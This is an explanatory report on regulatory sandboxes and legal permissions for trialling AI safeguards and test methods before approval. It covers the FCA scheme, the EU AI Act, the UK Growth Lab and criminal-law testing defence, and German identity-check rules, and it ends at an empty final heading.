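# Regulatory sandboxes for testing new AI safety and evaluation methods before approval

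## What a regulatory sandbox is, and what it means to approve a test or a safeguard

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised, time-limited scheme in which a regulator lets participants try something new under agreed conditions. Financial regulators popularised the idea in the 2010s as a way to test new payment and investment services on real customers, and governments have since applied it to artificial intelligence. Most sandboxes test products, but they can also test the methods people use to check products or protect the public from them.

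Suppose the law lets a bank verify a new customer's identity in only one way, by having an employee compare the customer's face with the passport. A software firm offers an automated check that uses a phone camera, and claims that it catches more forgeries than the employee does. The firm may well be right, but settling the matter requires testing the software on real customers and real forgers, rather than on forgers the firm has hired. The bank can't rely on the software until somebody has approved it, so the firm needs approval to gather the evidence that approval requires. An AI developer is in the same position if a regulator accepts only one procedure for measuring whether a chatbot gives dangerous instructions, and the developer has one that may be better.

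The bank could run the software alongside the employee and let the employee decide. This would avoid part of the problem, at double the cost, but it would not show how forgers behave once the software is the only check. A sandbox lets the firm collect that evidence while the regulator limits the damage if the firm is wrong.

### From payment services to AI

Regulators were running sandboxes before they had a name for them. In 2004 the central bank of the Philippines let two telephone companies pilot mobile money before any rules for it existed, watched what happened, and issued guidelines on electronic money five years later. The name and the usual format come from the UK's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which supervises financial firms. The Treasury had asked the FCA whether such a scheme was feasible, and the FCA's reply, *Regulatory sandbox* (2015), described a "safe space" for testing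 products, services, business models and delivery mechanisms "without immediately incurring all the normal regulatory consequences".

Its first worked example was automated investment advice. A firm would open its advice platform to a limited number of consumers, and human financial advisers would review the advice before any transaction went through. The firm would learn how its algorithm compared with human judgement, and a bad recommendation would cost the consumer nothing if the adviser caught it.

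The scheme opened for applications in June 2016, with two six-month test periods a year. According to the FCA's *Regulatory sandbox lessons learned report* (2017), 146 firms applied to the first two rounds, the regulator accepted 50, and 41 of those had tested or were testing by the time of the report. The other nine did not test, some because they could not secure the partners they needed. Around 90% of the firms that finished testing in the first round were heading for a wider launch. The FCA offered these numbers as early signs of success, which they are for a scheme meant to promote competition. But they measure firms' progress to market and not whether a safeguard stops what it is supposed to stop, so a sandbox for safeguards would need a different measure.

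The format still spread quickly. The Future of Privacy Forum think tank's *Balancing Innovation and Oversight* cites a 2025 count of more than 60 sandboxes for data, AI or technology worldwide, 31 of them national schemes focused on AI. The EU's AI Act of 2024 made sandboxes mandatory for every member state, though The Regulatory Review's *Will AI Regulatory Sandboxes Work?* found that only one of the 27 had one operating in May 2026. The UK has announced an AI Growth Lab, where ministers want to relax some rules under supervision.

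### Advice, or a lifted rule

People use "sandbox" for schemes with quite different legal effects. An advisory sandbox offers guidance or help with testing but doesn't waive any rules. Other sandboxes waive rules, or at least reduce the penalties for breaking them.

France's sandbox is advisory. Its data protection authority, the CNIL, has no power under EU law to suspend data protection rules, so it selects a few projects each year and advises them. One was a generative AI tool for jobseekers at France Travail, the public employment service. After advising on it, the CNIL recommended standard prompts that tell users to enter as little personal data as possible, and filters that block sensitive terms, according to FPF. Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can go further and grant a company up to two years of "regulatory mitigation", which may mean an exemption from state rules,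 a cap on fines, or time to fix a breach before any penalty. The EU AI Act's sandboxes fall between the two. They offer guidance and protect participants who follow it in good faith from administrative fines.

The FCA's own scheme is more modest than its reputation. The FCA listed four tools:

- individual guidance on how existing rules apply to the test;
- a letter promising no enforcement action, which the FCA would issue only where it was reasonably satisfied that the test broke none of its requirements;
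- restricted authorisation, a licence cut down to the size of the test;
- a waiver of a particular rule.

Only the waiver permits something that would otherwise be a breach. To grant one, the FCA had to find that complying with the rule would be unduly burdensome or would not achieve the rule's purpose, and that the waiver would not harm the FCA's objectives. It could not waive requirements that came from EU law. In the first year, the FCA used restricted authorisation more than any other tool.

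The type of sandbox needed for a new test or safeguard depends on whether it will replace the approved method. If the two run side by side, no rule needs lifting and advice is enough. If the new method will replace one that the law prescribes, even for a month, an advisory sandbox cannot help, because someone with the authority must suspend the requirement or accept the substitute.

### An AI system, a safeguard or a test method

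A sandbox can test three things. One is an AI system, such as the automated investment adviser above, to see whether it does its job without hurting its users.

Another is a safeguard: a technical or organisational measure meant to prevent or detect harm. The bank's automated identity check is one, and so is a filter that stops a chatbot from explaining how to make a poison. What matters most about a safeguard is its miss rate, the share of attacks or harmful cases that it fails to catch. (It matters too how many honest customers it turns away.)

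A test method, also called an evaluation method, is a procedure for measuring whether an AI system is safe or works as claimed. For example, an examiner might put a fixed list of 500 questions to a bank's chatbot and count its wrong answers about fees. A test method protects people only if someone acts on its result.

A face-matching identity check can be an AI system, a commercial product and a safeguard at the same time. One of the firms in the FCA's early rounds was testing a platform on which consumers could pay, log in and verify their identity with biometrics. A trial can test such a platform as a product, by measuring whether customers like it and whether it runs reliably, or as a safeguard, by measuring how many impostors get through. Good results as a product are not evidence that it works as a safeguard.

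A bad test method can also do more harm than a bad chatbot, because it harms the users of every unsafe system it passes. Suppose that 200 firms submit chatbots for examination and 40 of these are unsafe. A test method with a miss rate of 5% passes two of the 40, and one with a miss rate of 25% passes ten. Those ten receive the same certificate as the safe chatbots, so buyers and regulators have less reason to check them again. The misses are also systematic. If the 500 questions are all in English, every chatbot that misbehaves only in Polish will pass, and it will pass again on a retest with the same list. Developers who know the list may make this worse by tuning their systems to it. When the fault is discovered, withdrawing the method is not enough, because someone must also re-examine every system that relied on it. A regulator can therefore reasonably be more relaxed about an experimental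 chatbot with 1,000 users than about an experimental test that determines which chatbots reach millions.

Yet legislators and regulators drafted most sandboxes with products in mind. The FCA's definition covers products, services, business models and delivery mechanisms, though the FCA also suggested that technology for complying with regulation could go through a "virtual sandbox", an artificial environment with no real customers. *National Regulatory Sandboxes* (Divissenko, 2026), a commentary on the European Commission's proposal for common principles, describes a space where companies test innovative products before putting them on the market. Member states also spoke of new products and services when they agreed those principles in December 2026, according to The Brussels Times' *Regulatory sandboxes gain EU-wide support, aiming to ease risks for innovators*.

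The EU's detailed rules for AI sandboxes, adopted in November 2026, leave slightly more room for new safeguards. Their recitals, which Europalov's *KI-forordningen* (2026) reproduces, allow an authority to treat an AI system as innovative because of new compliance measures, stronger safeguards for fundamental rights or better safety performance. A new safeguard can therefore enter a sandbox as part of a system. The rules mention testing methodologies and benchmarks only as something sandbox work should generally align with. Of the five national approaches that FPF compare, only Singapore's is built around developing test methods, and Singapore favours guidance over hard law. Legal provisions for trying out a test method itself are therefore rare, at least among general sandbox rules. Anyone looking for a legal basis has to search narrower provisions about particular kinds of check.

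### How a method becomes approved

An approved method is a test method or safeguard that a law, a regulator or a recognised standard accepts as sufficient. Approval mostly changes what a firm has to prove. A firm that uses an approved method needs to show that it applied the method properly. A firm that uses another method, if the law allows one, must show equivalence, meaning that the method protects at least as well as the approved one.

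Legislators can write the method into the law, as in the passport example. Everyone then knows which method applies, and nobody can change it without amending the law.

A regulator can also accept the method, either in general guidance or in a decision addressed to one firm. This is quicker and easier to reverse, but it settles only that regulator's view. A firm that follows the FCA's individual guidance can be certain that the FCA will not act against it. However, the FCA warned that the Financial Ombudsman Service, which decides customers' complaints, would not have to follow compensation terms that a firm and the FCA had agreed for a test.

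The remaining route is through standards. Legislators set the goal, and a standards body writes the technical document that spells out how to meet it. In the EU, a company that follows a harmonised standard (one written at the Commission's request and officially recognised) is presumed to comply with the matching legal requirement. This keeps technical detail out of statutes, but everyone has to wait for the standards committees, which have run late on AI. Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) attributes the postponement of the AI Act's main duties for high-risk systems partly to late harmonised standards and partly to delays in setting up national authorities. The new dates are 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, depending on the type of system. Legislators did not tie these dates to the publication of any standard, so a company could come under the duties before there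 is a harmonised standard for meeting them.

Provisional approval is permission to use a method for a fixed period while someone gathers evidence on it. It can be given inside or outside a sandbox. The method counts as sufficient during that period, and the permission then lapses unless someone renews it or makes it permanent.

### The stages of a trial

A trial begins with an application. The FCA asked applicants whether the idea belonged to financial services, whether it was new, whether consumers stood to gain, whether the firm needed a sandbox, and whether it had researched the rules and the risks. After acceptance, a case officer and the firm agreed the limits of the test, how to measure its outcome, what the firm would report and how customers would be protected. Under the AI Act, a sandbox plan records such terms, including the trial's aims, conditions, timetable and methods. If the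 trial tests a new method, the plan also has to specify, before anyone has seen the results, which approved method it will be compared with and how many misses count as failure.

The authority then has a chance to refuse. In the FCA's scheme, no test started until the FCA allowed it. Elsewhere, an applicant notifies the authority and waits out an objection period, a set number of days in which the authority may refuse. Some laws add tacit approval, under which an application counts as approved if the authority does not answer in time. Tacit approval matters most when the authority is short of staff, because it spares the applicant a delay but exposes the public to the risk of a trial that nobody examined.

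The trial then runs for three months to two years in the schemes that FPF describes. The regulator caps its scale and sets protections. For customers, the FCA considered informed consent on the model of clinical trials, full compensation for losses backed by the firm's own capital, and the ordinary rights of any financial customer. It preferred to choose case by case. It also thought that asking for consent distorts the result, because cautious people opt out and the rest know that they are in a test. For a safeguard the distortion could be severe, since the people whose behaviour matters most are attackers, who would not agree to take part.

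Reports are written during the trial and at its end. In the FCA's scheme, the firm writes the final report and the regulator reviews it. Under the AI Act, the authority writes an exit report that describes what the participant did and what both sides learned.

The sandbox template for products fits methods worst at the evaluation stage. In the FCA's sequence, the regulator reads the final report, and the firm then decides whether to offer its product more widely. That is sensible for a payment app, because the firm must still satisfy customers and follow the ordinary rules. It would make no sense for a test method or a safeguard, because the firm that built it is the least suitable party to decide whether others may rely on it.

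A test can end early. The FCA required every firm to have an exit plan so that a test could close at any point with little harm to customers, and one firm used its plan when too few consumers signed up. Completing a trial does not amount to approval. The EU's rules for AI sandboxes state that neither taking part in a sandbox nor exiting it counts as approval. A lawyer interviewed for *AI and regulatory sandboxes* (Hodge, 2026) said that Austrian law also forbids participants to present their place in a sandbox as a "seal of approval". A method that has done well in a trial still needs a legislator, a regulator or a standards body to accept it. If none has done so by the day the permission runs out, its users go back to the approved method.

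## How the law permits an unapproved method to be used

A bank that relies on an unapproved identity check can face several legal risks at once. Its supervisor may fine it and may treat the accounts it opened as belonging to customers it never identified. A fraud victim may sue it, and a prosecutor may charge it if the rule it broke is a criminal one. Permission to run a trial usually removes only one or two of these risks, so participants need to know which liabilities remain.

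European lawmakers have enacted or proposed four forms of permission. From roughly weakest to strongest, they protect the participant from fines, lift the rule temporarily, provide a defence against criminal charges, or accept the new method as sufficient for the length of the trial. Lifting a rule can protect a firm more fully than a defence, because a defence leaves the offence in place and the defendant has to rely on it in court. The defence ranks higher here because the one discussed below covers conduct for which people otherwise go to prison, which is more than any sandbox for products offers.

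### Protection from fines

Under Article 57(12) of the EU's AI Act, authorities may not fine a sandbox participant for infringing the Act if the participant keeps to the sandbox plan and the terms of its participation, and follows the authority's guidance in good faith. The protection can extend to other laws. For example, the data protection authority may not fine the participant under data protection law if it actively supervised the trial and gave guidance on that law, but it may still do so if it had no part in the trial.

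The participant remains liable for any damage the experiment causes to third parties. Suppose a firm uses a sandbox to test a filter that should stop a medical chatbot from recommending dangerous doses. The filter misses one, and a patient follows the advice and ends up in hospital. If the firm did everything the authority asked, the authority will not fine it, but the patient can still sue. The authority's guidance might help the firm show that it took reasonable care, though a court does not have to accept the authority's view. The authority can also suspend the trial if it finds a significant risk that nobody can mitigate.

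This protection from fines may matter little in practice. Most of the Act's duties start when a provider places a system on the market or puts it into service, and Article 2(8) exempts research, testing and development before that point. A firm that keeps its chatbot in the laboratory therefore has almost no duties it could be fined for breaching. The main duties for high-risk systems will not apply until December 2027 at the earliest, so the risk of a fine is even lower for now.

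The objection is weaker once a trial involves real people, because the exclusion in Article 2(8) does not cover real-world testing, which has its own conditions. Data protection law also applies as soon as a firm handles personal data, with fines of up to €20 million or 4% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The value of Article 57(12) therefore depends largely on which authorities take part in the sandbox, and a firm gains a real benefit if its data protection authority is one of them.

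EU data protection law normally restricts the reuse of personal data for a purpose unrelated to the one for which an organisation collected it. Article 59 of the AI Act makes an exception for sandbox participants, who may reuse such data to develop, train and test an AI system that serves a substantial public interest in one of a few listed fields, including public health, transport and public administration. They may do so only if synthetic or anonymised data would not be adequate, and they must keep the personal data in a separate, protected environment and delete it at the end. A hospital could use this exception to check a triage chatbot's filter against old patient records, which is a much better test than using invented ones. A bank would struggle to use it for an identity check, since finance is not on the list.

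Article 57(12) has a more basic limit for someone with a new test method, because it removes a penalty but does not address what counts as sufficient proof. A provider that tried the method on its system must still prove that the system complies before selling it, and nobody has to accept the method's results as that proof.

### Lifting the rule for a time

The UK government wants to suspend the rule itself. A regulator such as the FCA can waive rules it wrote, but not an Act of Parliament. If an Act required an employee to compare a person's face with their passport, only Parliament, or a minister it had given the power, could lift that requirement. The proposed Regulating for Growth Bill would give ministers such a power in every sector, and the AI Growth Lab would be one of the schemes to use it.

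In October 2025 the UK government asked for evidence on how to set up the AI Growth Lab. The main open question was whether the government or the regulators should run it, according to the government's *New blueprint for AI regulation could speed up planning approvals*. The law firm Hogan Lovells, in *AI Growth Lab*, lists other questions, including how long a sandbox should last, who should be eligible, and whether a successful pilot would justify streamlined powers to make its changes permanent. An advisory version of the lab followed in June 2026.

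The government included the Bill in its legislative programme of 13 May 2026, which the Prime Minister's Office published as *The King's Speech 2026*. In *The Regulating For Growth Bill*, Carr (2026) quotes the government's case that the present system is "frequently complex, risk averse, slow to adapt" and a poor fit for modern technology. The Bill does not appear to have reached Parliament by September. On 7 September, in *Chancellor takes axe to delays holding back growth* (2026), HM Treasury still said that the Bill would deliver the sandbox powers, and promised that they would be ready to use in 2027. This account of the Bill therefore relies on descriptions of it, and the actual clauses may differ.

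The UK government's *Regulatory sandboxes* (2026), guidance for businesses from July, gives the fullest description of how this would work. Officials would first identify legislation that blocks an innovation. The government would then legislate for a sandbox, and firms would apply, agree the scope and safeguards, and test in the live market under monitoring. If the evidence showed that the approach was safe and effective, the government could ask Parliament to make the change permanent. The government promises defined time limits and the ability to pause or stop a test, but the guidance gives no maximum length.

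The guidance is almost entirely about products and services. The only hint of a broader scope is in medicine, where the UK government refers to real-world testing of "regulatory approaches" as well as healthcare products. A new way of checking whether a diagnostic tool works might count as a regulatory approach, but nothing suggests that anyone designed the powers for test methods.

A participant would stay bound by every rule that its sandbox did not lift. Its liability for damages is less clear, because the guidance promises "clear responsibilities" without mentioning compensation. Lifting a regulatory duty does not normally affect the law of negligence, so an injured customer could still claim that the firm had been careless. But victims can sue for breach of some statutory duties without proving carelessness, and lifting such a duty removes that claim. Lifting a rule can therefore leave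 customers worse off than only protecting the firm from fines, as Article 57(12) does, because under that article the breach still exists in law and the victim can cite it.

The limits on what ministers could lift have become vaguer over time. The October 2025 announcement put consumer protection and safety provisions outside the sandbox. In the House of Lords on 26 March 2026, the Liberal Democrat peer Earl Russell asked the minister, Baroness Lloyd of Effra, to confirm that safety obligations would be among the red lines that no sandbox could modify (Parallel Parliament, 2026). She stopped short of confirming this, replying that the powers would operate with "robust safeguards to protect fundamental rights and safety" and that the design had to balance rapid reform against public trust. Westminster Brief's *AI Growth Lab* gives her answer at greater length. The July guidance refers to maintaining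 standards and protections but names no provision that would be off limits.

A firm ban on ministers changing safety provisions is probably the safer choice for products, but it causes a problem for safeguards and test methods, because a rule that prescribes an approved safety check is itself a safety provision. Under such a ban, a sandbox could allow a trial of a delivery robot but not of a better way to test delivery robots. The law could instead protect the level of safety, allowing ministers to replace a prescribed check only with one that protects at least as well. This would be harder to police, since someone has to judge whether the replacement is good enough before the trial has produced its evidence.

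The constitutional worry is more about ministers' power than about firms. British lawyers call a power to amend an Act by regulation a Henry VIII power, after the king's use of proclamations to make law. Parliament can usually only accept or reject such regulations, and it almost always accepts them. Discussing the government's plans to steer how regulators promote growth, a lawyer at Pinsent Masons said he expects the extent of ministers' powers of direction to be among the most controversial parts of the Bill, especially in the Lords. A power to switch off legislation is open to the same objection.

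The Conservative peer Lord Holmes of Richmond raises a different objection. In the March debate, reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *AI Growth Lab* (2026), he called the lab "an excellent intervention" but pointed out that it needs primary legislation, as do a growing number of the government's other plans for AI. He would prefer one AI Bill covering all sectors to a series of separate ones. If Parliament first settled what AI developers owe the public, ministers would at least have a fixed standard for deciding what to suspend.

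The government's best reply is that it would have to legislate to open each sandbox and again to make any change permanent, so Parliament would consider the matter twice. How good a check this is depends on details that only the Bill can settle, in particular whether both Houses must vote before a sandbox opens. The second stage matters most, because by then the government will have spent money and prestige on the trial and will want it to have worked. The call for evidence floated streamlined powers to make changes permanent, which would weaken the check at that stage. HM Treasury's September announcement also reported that ministers had been told public consultations are not always required. This might weaken the check too, because consultation is one of the few ways in which people whose protections are about to be lifted hear about it beforehand.

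### A defence to a criminal charge

Testing an AI model's safeguards can be a crime, and the legal risk is greatest when the test finds a fault. For example, a developer may want to know whether its safeguards stop an image model from producing sexual images of children. The direct way to find out is to ask the model for one. If the safeguards fail, the tester has made an indecent image of a child, which is an offence under the Protection of Children Act 1978, and anyone who keeps the image as evidence risks a charge of possessing it.

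In its *Delegated powers memorandum* (2025), the UK government accepted that companies were legally blocked from such testing or faced significant legal risk. Developers could not tell when a safeguard had failed or check whether a fix had worked. They could search the training data for abusive images, or test the model on lawful requests and guess how it would respond to unlawful ones, but neither reliably shows what the model will do for someone determined to misuse it.

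Sections 111 and 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* now allow the Secretary of State to make regulations that give a defence to people he or she has authorised to carry out "technology testing activities". Testing qualifies if its purpose is to investigate whether someone made or adapted a technology to create prohibited material, or to find out whether the technology can be used to create it. The first purpose would suit an investigator examining a tool found on a suspect's computer, and the second would suit a developer checking an ordinary image model before release.

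The defence can apply to a dozen provisions of the law of England and Wales, with similar lists for Scotland and Northern Ireland. These provisions cover indecent images of children, extreme pornography, and the creation or sharing of intimate images of adults without consent. The list also includes an offence, created by the same Act, of making, possessing or supplying an image generator designed for child abuse material, with a maximum sentence of five years. That offence was not yet in force in late August 2026. It has its own narrower defences for preventing or investigating crime, for the intelligence agencies, and for Ofcom, the online safety regulator.

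The list in section 112 of the *Crime and Policing Act 2026* omits two offences created by sections 106 and 107 of the same Act, which cover possession of certain pornographic images. Both depend on whether a reasonable person would think the people shown were real, so a convincing AI-generated image could fall under them. Once these offences take effect, an authorised tester whose model produced such an image would have no defence under the scheme. The Secretary of State can add offences to the list by regulation. The memorandum justifies this power partly by the risk that Parliament will forget to update the list, as it seems to have done in this Act.

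The government may authorise anyone it considers to have a legitimate need to test, and the Act sets no criteria for choosing among applicants. An earlier version of the Bill allowed only the Secretary of State, or people named in regulations, to test image generators, and only for child abuse material. The final version covers more kinds of material and lets the government choose testers by administrative decision. In the memorandum, the UK government argues that the right testers will change over time, and that a slow process could leave periods when nobody may lawfully test a dangerous tool. It adds that the Secretary of State may authorise people in the Home Office or another department. The Home Office could therefore set the conditions, do some of the testing and check its own compliance, which is a reason for someone outside the department to inspect the work.

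The regulations may attach conditions to an authorisation, allow the Secretary of State to vary, suspend or withdraw it, set fees to recover the cost of running the scheme, and make breach of a condition an offence punishable with a fine. Both Houses of Parliament must approve the regulations in draft but have no say on individual authorisations, which the government describes as essentially a contractual or regulatory matter.

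The power to make the regulations came into force on 29 June 2026, but the defence will exist only once the Secretary of State makes them, which does not appear to have happened yet. Until then, a developer who runs the direct test takes the same risk as before.

The defence covers only the listed offences, so an authorised tester will still be subject to data protection law and to civil claims, for example by a real person whose likeness appears in a test image. A tester who ignores the conditions may face the new fine, and perhaps the original charge as well if the regulations make the defence depend on compliance.

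The scheme also falls short of a sandbox, because it lets people use a method to test AI models and their safeguards but does not evaluate the method itself. Section 111 does not require testers to compare the method with another or report their findings, and it sets no date by which authorisations must lapse, though ministers could add any of these requirements as conditions. A model that passes an authorised test gains no legal status. Allowing a test that was previously a crime is still a large step.

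### Provisional approval of a named technique

The German finance ministry's draft ordinance on video identification is the closest of the four to the bank's phone-camera check. Germany's law against money laundering requires banks to identify new customers. Since 2014 the financial supervisor, BaFin, has let them do so by video call, in which an employee looks at the customer and the identity document on screen. BaFin gave this permission in a circular, which it replaced with a stricter one in 2017. The Chaos Computer Club, an association of hackers, later campaigned against the method, and gematik, the agency for digital health services, initially banned it from healthcare.

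On 18 April 2024 the ministry published a draft that would give video identification a proper legal basis. *Video identification*, an article on the legal blog PayTechLaw, explains that a procedure meeting the draft's technical requirements would be legally presumed suitable, which would make it a fully approved method. The draft covers calls handled by a person alone and calls in which software carries out some of the steps. The ministry regards video identification as a "bridging technology" until partly or fully automated procedures become widespread.

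Section 17 of the draft is the legal basis for testing a safeguard, the fully automated identity check, with no employee on the call. A trial is meant to establish whether the automated procedure is as secure as the non-automated video call. Only credit institutions, German branches of foreign ones, and firms they commission may run a trial. The Federal Office for Information Security (BSI), the government's cybersecurity agency, must first carry out a summary review and confirm that a comparable level of security "is not excluded". Banks may not use the trial procedure to identify high-risk customers, for whom the law already requires extra checks.

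The preliminary review sensibly lets a trial start before the evidence for full approval exists. At that stage the BSI cannot know whether the software is as good as the employee, so it only has to find that this cannot be ruled out. The review screens out hopeless candidates, and the trial tests whether the others match the employee.

Excluding high-risk customers limits the damage a trial can do, but it also limits the evidence. The results can support approval for ordinary customers but give little reason to extend it to everyone. The benchmark is also a problem, because if the video call is as weak as its critics believed, software could match it and still let many forgers through. The ordinance would then lead to approval of a second poor method because it was no worse than the first. Legislators can avoid this by also requiring the software to meet a minimum standard.

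A bank in such a trial would keep most of its ordinary responsibilities. It would still have to monitor accounts and report suspicious transactions, and anyone whose identity a forger had used could still bring a claim. The bank would also be in breach if it used the software on an excluded customer. In their comments on the draft, the banks asked for clear criteria for judging a trial and an assurance that identity checks made during a trial would stay valid if it failed.

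The ministry was still analysing the comments when PayTechLaw wrote, and it does not appear to have adopted the ordinance since. The EU's new Anti-Money Laundering Regulation will govern how banks across the Union identify their customers from July 2027, so a national trial that began now might finish under different rules from those it was meant to inform.

Germany had by then provisionally approved automated video identification in another field. The Federal Network Agency supervises companies that issue electronic signatures, and these companies also have to identify their customers. Section 11 of the German Trust Services Act allows the agency to provisionally recognise an innovative identification method for up to two years. The BSI must agree, and an independent assessment body must first confirm that the method's security is equivalent. The two agencies monitor the method throughout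 the period. If they find a security risk, the Federal Network Agency can order extra measures, and it should prohibit the method if those are not enough.

The agency used this power for automated video identification in 2021. Because of the two-year limit, the recognition could not have lasted beyond 2023 without a further decision. In 2024 the finance ministry still treated fully automated checks by banks as needing a trial first. The Trust Services Act requires equivalence to be confirmed before anyone relies on the method, with monitoring for problems afterward, whereas section 17 would let banks rely on it after a summary review and measure equivalence during use. The Act's approach is safer for the public. Section 17's approach can reveal things about real forgers that no assessment body can find out in advance, but it needs good criteria for failure, which the banks asked for.

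### Equal treatment and legal certainty

All four permissions let one person do what would get another fined or prosecuted, and lawyers have long been uneasy about that. The rule of law is usually taken to require that the same rules apply to everyone in the same position. If one bank may replace its employees with software and its competitor may not, the first saves money because an official picked it. The first bank's customers also get a different level of protection than the second's, and probably had no say in it.

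The standard reply is that an experiment requires different treatment. If every bank switched at once, there would be no others to compare them with, and any flaw in the software would reach every customer in the country. Courts have broadly accepted this, with conditions. In the *Arcelor* case of 2008, a steelmaker complained that the EU's new emissions trading scheme covered steel but not aluminium or chemicals. Advocate General Poiares Maduro, who advised the Court of Justice, thought such unequal treatment was acceptable in a legislative experiment if it was temporary and objective criteria determined who took part. The Court upheld the scheme, allowing the legislature to proceed step by step. Since 2003, France's constitution has also permitted experimental provisions with a limited purpose and duration.

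By these standards the German draft does fairly well. It defines by category who may take part, although payment companies, which also have to identify customers, could ask why only banks qualify. The British testing defence does worse because the Act contains no selection criteria or end date, so regulations would have to supply both. Most sandboxes select participants by the quality of their applications, which favours firms with good lawyers. It also makes the evidence less reliable, since a method may work well because unusually careful firms are using it. Drawing lots among qualified applicants would be fairer and would teach the regulator more. Regulators seldom do this, perhaps because it is hard to justify to a minister who wants the most promising firms admitted.

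Legal certainty requires that people can find out what the law is and plan accordingly. Experiments make this harder because the rules differ between firms and change on a set date. A bank's customer may not know that the identity check she has just passed is experimental, and another bank that relies on that check may not know either. Publishing the names of the participants, the rules lifted for them and the end date removes much of this uncertainty.

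A better reply is that a statute naming the permitted trial and its conditions is often clearer than the alternative, which is to rely on the authorities' toleration. German banks have relied since 2014 on their supervisor's circulars, without an ordinance behind them. British developers who wanted to test their models had to guess whether a prosecutor would treat them as researchers or as offenders.

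It does so only if it also deals with failure, and the banks' second demand is fair on this point. Suppose that 50,000 people open accounts through an automated check, and the trial then shows that the software misses too many forgeries. If every identification becomes invalid overnight, the bank must identify 50,000 people again while possibly being in breach of the law for each of them, and few banks would volunteer for such a trial. But if every identification stays valid, the forgers keep their accounts. The legislator can instead promise that the bank will face no penalty for having used the method during the trial, but still require it to identify those customers again by an approved method within, say, six months, starting with the most suspicious accounts. The bank would then know before it signed up what it would have to do if the trial failed.

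## Notifying the regulator, and its power to object

An authority can refuse a trial only if it is notified in time and has staff available to review the documents. The German draft on identity checks requires the bank to wait until the cybersecurity agency has given its view. Under a law with tacit approval, the trial can go ahead if the authority misses its deadline.

Under the EU's AI Act, a firm can enter a sandbox only after the authority admits it. But in some member states, a firm that wants to test a high-risk AI system on real people outside a sandbox may start after 30 days without a reply from the authority.

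### Getting into an EU sandbox

Article 58 of the Act sets out principles for admission and leaves the details to the Commission. The Commission published a draft on 2 December 2025, took comments for four weeks, and adopted the final version on 10 November 2026 as Implementing Regulation 2026/2487, according to Europalov. By then, the Digital Omnibus on AI, a package of amendments to the Act, had given member states a year beyond the original deadline of 2 August 2026 to set up their sandboxes, as Pala reported in *EU adopts new AI rules, postpones high-risk obligations* (2026). Several states may share one sandbox.

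Any company or public body that provides an AI system, or plans to, can apply. The system must not be on the market yet, unless it has changed substantially, according to newmoney's *ΕΕ*, a Greek press summary of the final rules. The draft, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) …/* (2025), asks for little at this stage: a form describing the applicant and the project. The authority then considers at least five things:

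- whether the applicant needs a sandbox, because of some regulatory or practical difficulty;
- how much regulators would learn, and how widely the lessons would apply;
- what the project would contribute to the public interest and EU policy;
- how mature and economically viable the proposal is;
- how innovative the AI system is.

The authority has three months to tell the applicant its decision. The marked-up text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 58* shows that the Omnibus didn't change this period. Neither Article 58 nor the draft gives any legal effect to a failure to reply, and an applicant can't be admitted by default because a participant needs a sandbox plan that both sides have agreed. An applicant can appeal a finding of ineligibility or the outcome of the selection. The final recitals add that it has a right to be heard, to see its file and to receive reasons. They don't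 mention an authority that never replies, so the applicant would then have to rely on any remedy its national law offers against official inaction.

Most of the detail comes only after selection, in the sandbox plan. Under the draft, the plan must give a timeline with an end date, the project's aims and scope, and the legal requirements it will examine. It must also state whether the system handles personal data, set out safeguards against the likely risks, and include a plan for any real-world testing. The draft does not require the plan to name the approved method used for comparison or the number of misses that would count as failure, but these requirements are only a minimum, so a knowledgeable authority can insist on both.

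Article 58 sets no maximum length for participation, which lasts as long as the project's complexity and scale justify. The authority can extend it, but the draft requires both sides to agree on an extension at least 30 days before the planned end. Small and medium-sized firms normally pay nothing, while the final recitals allow authorities to charge others the actual cost. A firm from outside the EU must pay and appoint a representative in the Union who takes responsibility for its participation.

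These admission rules suit applicants with a new AI system. Since the Commission widened what the draft counts as innovation, they also suit applicants with a new safeguard that is an AI system or part of one. But a laboratory whose only product is a better set of questions for testing chatbots does not provide an AI system, so it cannot apply alone. It can apply with a chatbot developer, because Article 58 lets providers apply together with "other relevant third parties".

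Article 58 also requires sandboxes to facilitate the development of tools for testing and benchmarking AI systems. Under the draft, authorities would publish tools that had proven relevant to compliance with the Act, provided that publication did not infringe anyone's intellectual property. A laboratory's test questions could therefore appear on an official website after a successful project. This would help the laboratory find customers, but it would not make the questions an approved method, and any developer could then tune a chatbot to them.

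The final regulation also lets the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises the largest AI models, set up an EU-level sandbox for the AI systems it supervises under Article 75(1) of the Act. These include systems, such as chatbots, that a company has built on its own general-purpose model. The AI Office would have to work closely with national authorities and give priority to small firms and "small mid-caps", which have outgrown the usual definition of a small or medium-sized company.

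### The data protection authority's part

The authority that runs a sandbox is often not the one that enforces data protection law. Under the recitals of the final regulation, the data protection authority should take part and supervise if the project uses personal data. The firm has a reason to want this, because it is protected from data protection fines only if that authority was involved. The Omnibus also amended Article 58 to require the common rules to cover the involvement of data protection authorities.

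The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees how EU institutions handle personal data, commented on the draft on 6 March 2026. Its most practical complaint was that a project's aims and scope appeared in the sandbox plan but not among the selection criteria, so an authority might admit a firm and only then discover that it lacked the means to supervise the project. The EDPS wanted authorities to consider aims and scope during selection, and also to ask which other authorities the project would need. It doubted that regulators could judge "economic viability" at all, and pointed out that the AI Act doesn't mention it. The recitals of the final regulation mention a proposal's maturity but no longer its viability.

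The EDPS also wanted the plan to specify which categories of personal data the participant would use, and how. It asked the Commission to state in a recital that sandbox participants still need a valid legal basis for using personal data. The Act's special permission to reuse data covers only certain public-interest projects, and a firm with another kind of project might assume that admission to a sandbox was enough. The final recitals contain no such statement, which is unfortunate because a start-up is more likely to make that mistake than a bank with a legal department.

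The final rules better reflect other EDPS suggestions. The draft required authorities to inform the AI Office when they terminated a project, but it used "suspension" and "termination" loosely. The EDPS asked the Commission to clarify that the duty also covered temporary suspensions. According to newmoney, authorities must now report both temporary and permanent suspensions without undue delay and give reasons. The final recitals also call for authorities that protect fundamental rights to be involved when a project touches on their work, which partly meets the EDPS's request for mutual consultation.

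None of this notifies the public. The people a firm tests its system on may hear about the trial from the firm, but neither the Act nor the draft gives outsiders a period to object before the trial begins.

### Testing on real people outside a sandbox

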